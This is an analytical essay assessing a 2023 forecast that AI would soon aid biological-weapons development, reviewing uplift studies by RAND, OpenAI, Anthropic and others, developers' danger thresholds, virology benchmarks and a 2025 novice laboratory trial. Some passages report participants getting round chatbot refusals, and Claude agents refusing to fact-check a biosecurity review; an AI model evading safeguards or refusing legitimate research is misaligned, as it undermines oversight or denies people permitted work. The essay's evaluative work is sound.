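The essay's most quoted line on timing is "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023," which appears in the Irish Times article *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). The line is of little use for scoring the forecast because it would be true even if the danger were due in 2040.

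In June 2026, shortly before the forecast period ended, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks to cybersecurity had become real and that biological risks "may soon follow". He now judged that the cyber danger had come first, although his testimony had focused on biology and treated cyberattacks as an afterthought. If "biological risks" means the capability he described in 2023, he was moving its expected arrival towards or past the original deadline without saying so. If it means actual danger to the public after accounting for safeguards, he was making a separate claim, and the 2023 forecast must still be judged against its original deadline.

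His later account of the period is also milder than his testimony. In the June essay he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear AI "might in the future" be capable of producing biological weapons, but unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He wrote that Anthropic had therefore settled on asking for transparency laws. But in July 2023 he had asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and had told the senators they did not have much time. He did not call for mandatory testing again until 2026.

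Amodei never openly changed the date of his forecast. His January 2026 essay is consistent with a deadline of July 2026, and only the June essay puts that in doubt. The claim itself changed more, from a model that supplies every missing piece to models that pose "real risks", and then to one that can help a particular kind of graduate. Test results from 2025 and 2026 can show whether any of these models arrived by the deadline, but anyone scoring the forecast should use the 2023 wording, because Amodei wrote the later versions after seeing some of the results.

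## The 2024 studies that found little uplift, and the verdict of false alarm

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment comparing participants who had a chatbot and the internet with participants who had only the internet. The pathogen studies of 2023 had lacked such a comparison. Neither organisation reported a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot, and by the end of April a Washington think tank was citing both results as a lesson about premature alarm. But the models tested dated from the summer of 2023, around the time Amodei told the Senate that AI systems could not yet do what he feared.

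### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. Twelve main teams worked on four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND called the two chatbots A and B to avoid singling out a company. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

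Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a very low score in one area would pull the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 5 and 1, for instance, give 2.2 instead of 3.

The plans from teams with chatbots scored slightly worse than those from internet-only teams, averaging 3.30 against 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

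With only four internet-only teams, the results depended heavily on who was in them. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, or about 360 people. Three extra teams showed how much a team's members could affect its score. Two teams who knew little about biology or chatbots scored 1.25 and 2.12, among the lowest scores. A team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the group discussion held for the other plans, whose scores fell by more than half a point on average afterward.

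The result is also harder to interpret because the chat logs show that chatbot A refused many detailed questions. One team reported having "defaulted to using Google instead". Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023, but chatbot A may have been able to answer questions it refused. If so, its result partly reflects its safeguards. The researchers did not test a model without safeguards.

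The Chatbot B results are better evidence that the capability was missing. Chatbot B answered more readily, and one team said its safeguards were easy to get round, yet the teams using it averaged only 2.96. One of those teams was pleased with the information it got but received the lowest score of the twelve.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn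 how to make a whole weapon. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10.

| Comparison with internet only | Scale | Average difference with AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, both chatbots | 1–9 | −0.22 | No (p = 0.64) |
| RAND, chatbot A | 1–9 | +0.12 | No (p = 0.87) |
| RAND, chatbot B | 1–9 | −0.56 | No (p = 0.25) |
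| OpenAI, experts | 1–10 | +0.88 | Not after correction |
| OpenAI, students | 1–10 | +0.25 | Not after correction |

OpenAI compared the groups on many tasks and measures, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. The company therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, a result would need a p-value below 0.5 percent. None of OpenAI's results met this stricter cut-off, but a footnote disclosed that if the company had tested only total accuracy, "this difference would be statistically significant".

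Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that. He wrote that the point of the study was to find out whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that researchers need no correction for the one question they set out to answer. He was right about that, and OpenAI warned that in this kind of testing, missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

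Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he pointed out that five coin tosses all come up heads only once in 32 tries. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better researchers, it would tend to do better on all of them. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in its favour would still occur about 17 percent of the time.

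The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students who used GPT-4 had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their training or because of the unrestricted model, which weakens it as evidence against the fear that AI would mainly help amateurs. Neither version could browse the web, which may also have made GPT-4 less useful.

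OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift". This is too confident, because OpenAI itself said the study could detect "only very large effect sizes". Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations might have overstated their findings because the participants had only made plans or looked up information. Nobody in either study attempted the laboratory work, which novices did in a 2025 trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

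### The case for calling it a false alarm

On 30 April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that often opposes new technology regulation, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. It described an "about-face" among experts and called this a reminder of the dangers of premature regulation. Besides the RAND and OpenAI studies, it cited a paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body set up by Congress.

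Part of this verdict was well supported. Several warnings in 2023 concerned the chatbots people were already using. Bengio told the Senate that misuse was possible with present systems, and a Vox headline said that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Researchers then compared chatbots with web search, as critics had been asking, and found no clear advantage. Even if a chatbot had raised the average plan's score in RAND's exercise by a full point, about the smallest change the exercise could reliably detect, the plan would have scored around 4.5. Plans at that level still have several flaws that need fixing before anyone reaches the laboratory.

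The history of terrorism also supported the sceptics. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, which appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as Walsh's article did, argued that getting the materials is a smaller barrier than learning to handle living organisms, which takes long trial and error. A chatbot that finds papers faster does little to teach that skill.

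Some experts had proposed banning open-source language models altogether, though the evidence of danger was weak. ITIF argued that a ban would have seriously stifled innovation without addressing the underlying biosecurity problems. It preferred strengthening existing biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses. ITIF did not estimate how much harm a ban would have done, but it would clearly have taken useful tools from many researchers and small companies, while the published papers that helped RAND's best team would have stayed online.

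*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) put the sceptical case more carefully. It reviewed four studies or company tests of chatbots and biological weapons, and found that none demonstrated a statistically significant increase in risk over the internet alone. It also noted that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four, so the results were less independent than they looked. Its conclusion covered "current" models, and it called for better methods to study future ones.

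By the spring of 2024, there was little support for the claim that 2023 chatbots had already made biological weapons easy to plan. The two tests had not disproved it, since both could have missed a moderate benefit. But the people making the claim needed evidence for it, and the best available experiments had produced nothing conclusive.

### How the qualifications disappeared

ITIF's claim of a reversal is much less convincing. It said that RAND's January report "essentially reverses the tone" of an assessment from the year before. But RAND's summary of that earlier assessment, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, said that AI could produce worrying text and left the practical effect to future research, which the January report provided. OpenAI had not reversed its position either, since it wrote that future systems might offer "sizable benefits to malicious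 actors".

The third source supported ITIF even less. NSCEB's staff paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) said that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, but ITIF's quotation omits the sentence's opening words, "At this time". The paper cited RAND's study for this sentence, so ITIF was partly counting the same evidence twice. It also urged developers to think about early guardrails before the models became more sophisticated, which is close to what Amodei had asked for.

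Other summaries also stated the results more strongly than the studies had. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item, said existing models were "not capable" of helping anyone plan such an attack. The study had found no significant difference among twelve teams, though the item did limit its conclusion to "today's LLMs". *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item on OpenAI's study in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk", although OpenAI had called its result inconclusive.

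### Nine months into a forecast of two to three years

ITIF listed Amodei's Senate testimony among the early warnings that experts had since abandoned. It quoted him fairly, including his condition about guardrails and a rough version of his date, "in the next few years". But only nine months had passed since the hearing, and the period he had given would not begin for another fifteen months.

The studies also had not tested nine months of progress. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and RAND used models available that summer. Amodei had called the help from such models incomplete and unreliable, so the failure to find a large benefit is about what one would expect from his testimony. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they called the durability of their finding "an open question".

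The results were still relevant to the forecast, because Amodei had extrapolated from models that he believed already gave some help. If they gave none, the models had further to go than he thought. As an invented example, suppose a reader gave his forecast a 30 percent chance of coming true. Suppose two small studies of 2023 models would both find nothing significant 80 percent of the time if the capability was on its way, and 95 percent of the time if it was not. After two such null results, the reader should lower the estimate to about 27 percent. Null results from weak tests of old models should therefore lower confidence in such a forecast only slightly.

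A forecast that something will exist by a certain date can come true early, but it usually cannot be proven false until that date has passed. Anyone who declares it false sooner is predicting that the thing will not arrive in the time left. ITIF implicitly made that prediction when it declared the warning false, and it gave no date or test result that would show it was mistaken. Bengio had made the opposite error in the Senate by declaring the same warning fulfilled too soon. Both based their judgments on what chatbots could do in 2023.

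ITIF could have opposed a ban on open models without dismissing the forecast, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, did in July 2024. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict the ones then available. Its full report said the evidence did not show that restrictions were appropriate at the time, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". That position gave open-source developers most of what ITIF wanted, and it would hold up even if later models proved dangerous.

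### Repeating the comparison with newer models

In 2025, OpenAI forecast that upcoming models would reach its "High" level for biology, only seventeen months after its study. Fortune (2025) reported that the company meant successors to its o3 model. By then, other researchers were repeating the comparison with web search.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several leading models of mid-2025, including o3. Across eight sets of computer-based biology problems, these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large effect. Safeguards hindered them much less than they had hindered RAND's chatbot A teams, with 89.6 percent of participants reporting little difficulty getting information with potentially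 dangerous uses.

The study had only 57 participants, who answered questions rather than planning attacks. On three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Zhang and colleagues still provide good evidence that the small gain OpenAI found for students in 2024 could not be used to predict how much the models of 2025 would help novices.

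RAND itself published a very different view at the end of 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and that flawed safety tests had given false reassurance. All three models came out after ITIF's article, the first only about two weeks later. But Brent and McKelvey based their judgment of the danger on their own conversations with the models. Like the 2023 classroom exercise, their work had no internet-only group for comparison, so it cannot overturn a controlled result.

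A much larger planning study from July 2026 points the other way. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with 139 participants in the biology part. The researchers, mostly at Amazon, used an unreleased model. They found no material uplift in biology. They did find it for radiological weapons, but reported that it fell below their threshold after further safety training and filtering.

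Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both plans written from scratch and revisions of existing plans, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would have been slightly too small. Even so, the result is a better basis for scepticism than anything ITIF had in 2024, because the sample was far larger and the model much newer. It is also consistent with Zhang's result, since a novice may answer biology questions far more accurately and still write a poor plan. But Gupta and colleagues tested only one model, and Amodei's forecast was about AI systems in general, so their result cannot refute it if another model succeeded before the deadline.

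## The 2025 decisions to treat models as near the biological threshold

In mid-2025, three leading developers each announced that a new model might be close to their danger threshold for biology. Anthropic did so on 22 May, OpenAI on 17 July and Google DeepMind on 1 August. None said its model had passed the threshold.

### Three announcements

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it had released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds filters that check questions and answers during a conversation, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Claude Opus 4, but "could not rule out the need" for it because the model had clearly outperformed its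 predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests. Anthropic could return to ASL-2 if further testing put the model below the threshold.

The timing was partly planned. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready and to start improving the protections. Opus 4 would therefore probably have had the same safeguards on the same day even if it had been somewhat less capable.

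In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It did so while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of that level, and that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together push a model past it. OpenAI still used the phrase "on the cusp" in December, so the July decision doesn't mark a sudden jump in ability.

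Google DeepMind judged in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] scenarios and stages" to reach an early alert threshold. The company said "further study" was needed to determine whether the model had reached the actual danger level, which Google calls a critical capability level. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert means that a model may reach the critical level "before the evaluations are run again". Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the equivalent alert threshold for help with cyberattacks.

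### Whom each threshold is about

The three companies used different thresholds. Anthropic's applies to a model that could give people with only a basic technical education substantial help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons. Google's applies to a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so bring about "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

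| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN Uplift Level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with few resources |
| What the model helps them do | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Follow scientific protocols that could lead to mass casualties |
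| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Not using generative AI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions limit how much the person already knows, while Google's limits the person's resources. A trained virologist with no money could count under Google's definition but not under the other two. A rich cult without a biologist could count under Anthropic's but probably not under Google's.

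Anthropic's own wording of the threshold also varies, which affects whether a model passes it. The formal definition has an "or" between producing and deploying a weapon, so substantial help with either would be enough. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's test results, describes the threshold as help to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. Because Opus 4 was much better at some stages than others, a reader could argue that it had already passed the threshold under the "or" wording, but the case is considerably weaker under "and".

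### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Most were rule-out tests, which can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. For instance, a model that cannot answer basic questions about why an experiment failed probably cannot coach a beginner through one. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has the dangerous capability, which usually requires a trial with people and takes much more work.

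A high score on a rule-out test does not settle whether a model is dangerous. Google reasons the same way about its multiple-choice questions, which cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. As models improve, a company can therefore run out of tests that rule out the danger well before it has one that proves it. All three announcements came when the danger could be neither ruled out nor proven.

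The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic requires stronger protections for a model once it can no longer show that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure that a model lacks the capability before releasing it with ordinary safeguards. Tests leave the developer 97 percent sure about one model and 85 percent sure about the next. The developer adds safeguards to the second model, even though it still thinks that model probably lacks the capability.

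Treating a model as dangerous when the danger can't be ruled out can be a sensible policy, since unnecessary filters mostly inconvenience biologists, while a lack of necessary filters could contribute to many deaths. But under this policy, the decision to treat a model as near the threshold is weak evidence that it has the capability. OpenAI has since used similar reasoning for hacking, writing in 2026 that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model.

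### Anthropic's planning trial and other tests

The most quoted evidence behind the ASL-3 decision is a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten participants. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

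The control group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold gain for Opus 4, compared with 1.53-fold for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. RAND had found no significant gain with the chatbots of 2023, but it tested them with their safeguards on.

Anthropic had also said that a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a gain of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the capability.

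That was reasonable with groups this small. Anthropic reported both averages with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If those are margins of error, the true gain could be as low as 1.3 times (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 divided by 12). Neither extreme is likely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's lines.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI noticed that the upper line may have been impossible to reach. It was set at five times the control group's score of 25 percent, which is 125 percent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would require 105 percent if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Unless the scale goes above 100, a trial with this control group could have reassured Anthropic but could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous.

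Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less, significant risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
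| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete working design | Not reached |

Opus 4 did the two virology tasks, which covered design work and laboratory protocols, without a human participant. On one of them, its best result in five attempts was above the threshold for ruling the capability *in*. Anthropic wrote only that the model's performance on the two tasks "increases our level of concern". On the weapons-knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because humans graded it.

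Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it still made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Some of Anthropic's outside testers said it behaved "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". That impression clearly mattered to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check it.

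Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake, whether or not they used Claude. On this evidence, Opus 4 did not yet supply all the missing pieces. Amodei had forecast that AI would do so, but the period in which he expected this was still two months away.

### What OpenAI's testers found

OpenAI's evidence was less dramatic. On many tasks, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High. ChatGPT agent was better than any earlier OpenAI model at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

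ChatGPT agent had improved mainly at finding and combining published information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for several developers, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required thorough literature searches. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found that it could handle several related requests at once and give accurate references to obscure papers.

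OpenAI asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. The people it would help most were therefore more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI treated help for experts as a separate concern and added safeguards against it.

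The company also ran a trial with people who had a technical background outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents, one with only web search and similar resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI tested whether the gain was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counted as a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing whether the gain was smaller than that would give about 0.05 and 0.01. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large gain, but not against a modest one.

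But these participants used ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on, as OpenAI planned to sell it. The result shows what a beginner could get out of that product but very little about what the underlying model could do, so it doesn't prove that the High classification was wrong.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) figured in the work of all three companies. SecureBio introduced it in April 2025 to measure how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 combinations. The questions avoid explicitly hazardous material and are supposed to be impossible to answer by searching the web.

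Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks models' scores on the test.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 31% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
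| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |

If beating virologists on this test were the threshold, models would have crossed it by December 2024, five months before the ASL-3 decision. Anthropic used the expert average as its warning line for the VCT, but it released Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 even though the model scored above that line. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, it regarded the VCT as "saturated", meaning the test could no longer separate the models that worried the company from those that didn't.

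Scores are only comparable when companies use the same test format. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent gives a human average of 40 percent on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. The average is probably that high because OpenAI used an easier scoring method. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above it.

The VCT also helps show when open-weight models caught up, which was hard to judge from general ability scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes results for 13 models on the questions without images. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese open model, got 52 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. Without the images, these results can't be compared exactly with the table above. But on this kind of knowledge, open models have very probably passed the level that closed ones had reached when Anthropic made its decision, so the argument that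 open models are harmless can no longer rest on their ignorance of virology.

### Do the tests measure the danger?

A model that answers virology questions better than virologists do may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it "an open question" how scores on the organisation's own tests translate into changes in real-world risk.

Three weeks after the ASL-3 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) published the fullest early critique, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They argued that a low score on such a benchmark is reassuring but a high score is very hard to interpret. For example, one popular benchmark tests whether models can find errors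 that its designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other tests because it covers unwritten practical knowledge. But a written test can't measure manual skill, and none of the companies' tests did much to measure whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory. People who doubt that AI can enable bioweapons usually point to these two obstacles.

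Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified". These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic's rule required stronger safeguards if the danger was plausible, and Ho and Berg thought it was. Anthropic had not claimed that Opus 4 could enable an amateur to develop such a weapon, so showing that the evidence for this is weak does not refute its position.

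Late in 2024, Peppin and colleagues had asked for precise threat models and for tests with proper controls and realistic conditions. Anthropic's planning trial had a control group, but participants spent two days writing a plan, which is far from carrying one out. The gap was still large enough in 2026 to warrant a literature review. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduced that review, which covers how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, used to work for Signature Science, a contractor that helped build or run tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI. He admires the people doing this work, so hostile outsiders are not the only ones who say that test scores are far from measuring risk.

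Anthropic answered some of the objections in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). It agreed that text-based trials are "imperfect proxies" but argued that they make the danger plausible. It also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that practical skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics believe.

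That reading is fair, though the same result can also support the sceptics. If beginners can manage the procedures with only the internet, the need for practical skill protects the public less than people hoped, but AI also adds less to the danger. Results from eight people doing simple tasks are weak evidence either way, and Anthropic was by then co-sponsoring a larger laboratory trial. The company also said that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

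### Companies grading themselves

In each case, the company that built the model also chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to publish. Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have a reason to under-report dangerous abilities, or not to look hard for them, because a bad result means extra cost and delay.

The safeguards also catch legitimate use. In a deliberately difficult set of conversations, about 35 percent of those that OpenAI's biology monitor flagged were acceptable. Turner asked a group of Claude agents to fact-check his review, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he gave up and checked the facts himself.

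Companies also have a motive to exaggerate, because announcing a dangerously capable model advertises its capability. Anthropic had been warning about biological misuse since 2023, so a model that seemed to confirm the warning was good for the company's reputation. The announcement drew press attention, including Perrigo's TIME exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which opened with the company's chief scientist saying that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic.

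Neither motive explains the ASL-3 decision very well on its own. A company trying to avoid costs could have declared the model safe because the 2.53-fold result was below its own limit of 2.8. One that wanted to frighten people is unlikely to have published that limit. Outsiders can't determine much more than this because Anthropic keeps the grading rubric and some of its other thresholds secret. Some of that secrecy is necessary to avoid helping attackers, but Ho and Berg thought that this didn't explain all the omissions, such as the range of possible scores in the planning trial.

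A bigger distortion comes from companies that did not test their models or did not publish the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Because a developer that runs no tests will not announce that it has reached a threshold, the mid-2025 dates reflect which companies were testing as well as what their models could do. OpenAI released o3 a month before Anthropic released Opus 4 and made no comparable announcement, although o3 outscored later Claude models on the VCT.

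### The classification in late 2026

OpenAI has kept its biological classification at High since July 2025. It next applied that classification to GPT-5's main reasoning model, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". OpenAI had relied on a general sense that small improvements were adding up, but *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) instead reports that two new models each passed the company's "indicative thresholds" on three of four tests.

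All four tests consist of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI chose them because it hypothesises that practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main things novices lack. If that is right, passing three of the tests is meaningful evidence that the models have the capability. But if the real obstacle is manual skill or access to materials, the models could pass all four and the classification would still be a precaution. OpenAI still says it is "treating" the models as High, as it did in 2025. Amodei had been similarly tentative in January 2026.

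OpenAI's next level up is "Critical", for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could itself complete the whole engineering process without human help. The August models passed neither of the two tests that OpenAI counted towards it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it again rated the model High for biology, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), but Critical for cybersecurity.

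Outside testers broadly agreed about the biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described the model as highly capable but found no "distinct step change" from earlier ones. SecureBio also found that an early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the other protections had failed. Finding it is still a good reason to let outsiders test a model before its release.

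OpenAI also invited two pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous ideas from an unrestricted copy of the model using only simple, open-ended requests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is somewhat reassuring about the Critical threshold, but the High threshold concerns known threats, for which a novice doesn't need a creative model. In another new test, GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test should cause concern.

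## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices and its 2026 reanalysis

The tests behind the 2025 threshold decisions mostly measured what people or models could write. That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site measured what beginners could do at a laboratory bench with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, its February 2026 paper on the trial, reports no significant difference on the main outcome. People who doubted the danger and people who feared it could both explain that result, but their explanations lead to different predictions about newer models.

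### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half studied biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with all chatbots blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its ASL-3 protections a month earlier. For the trial, the models ran without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

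Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce on its own. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

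The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the rates for each task.

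| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
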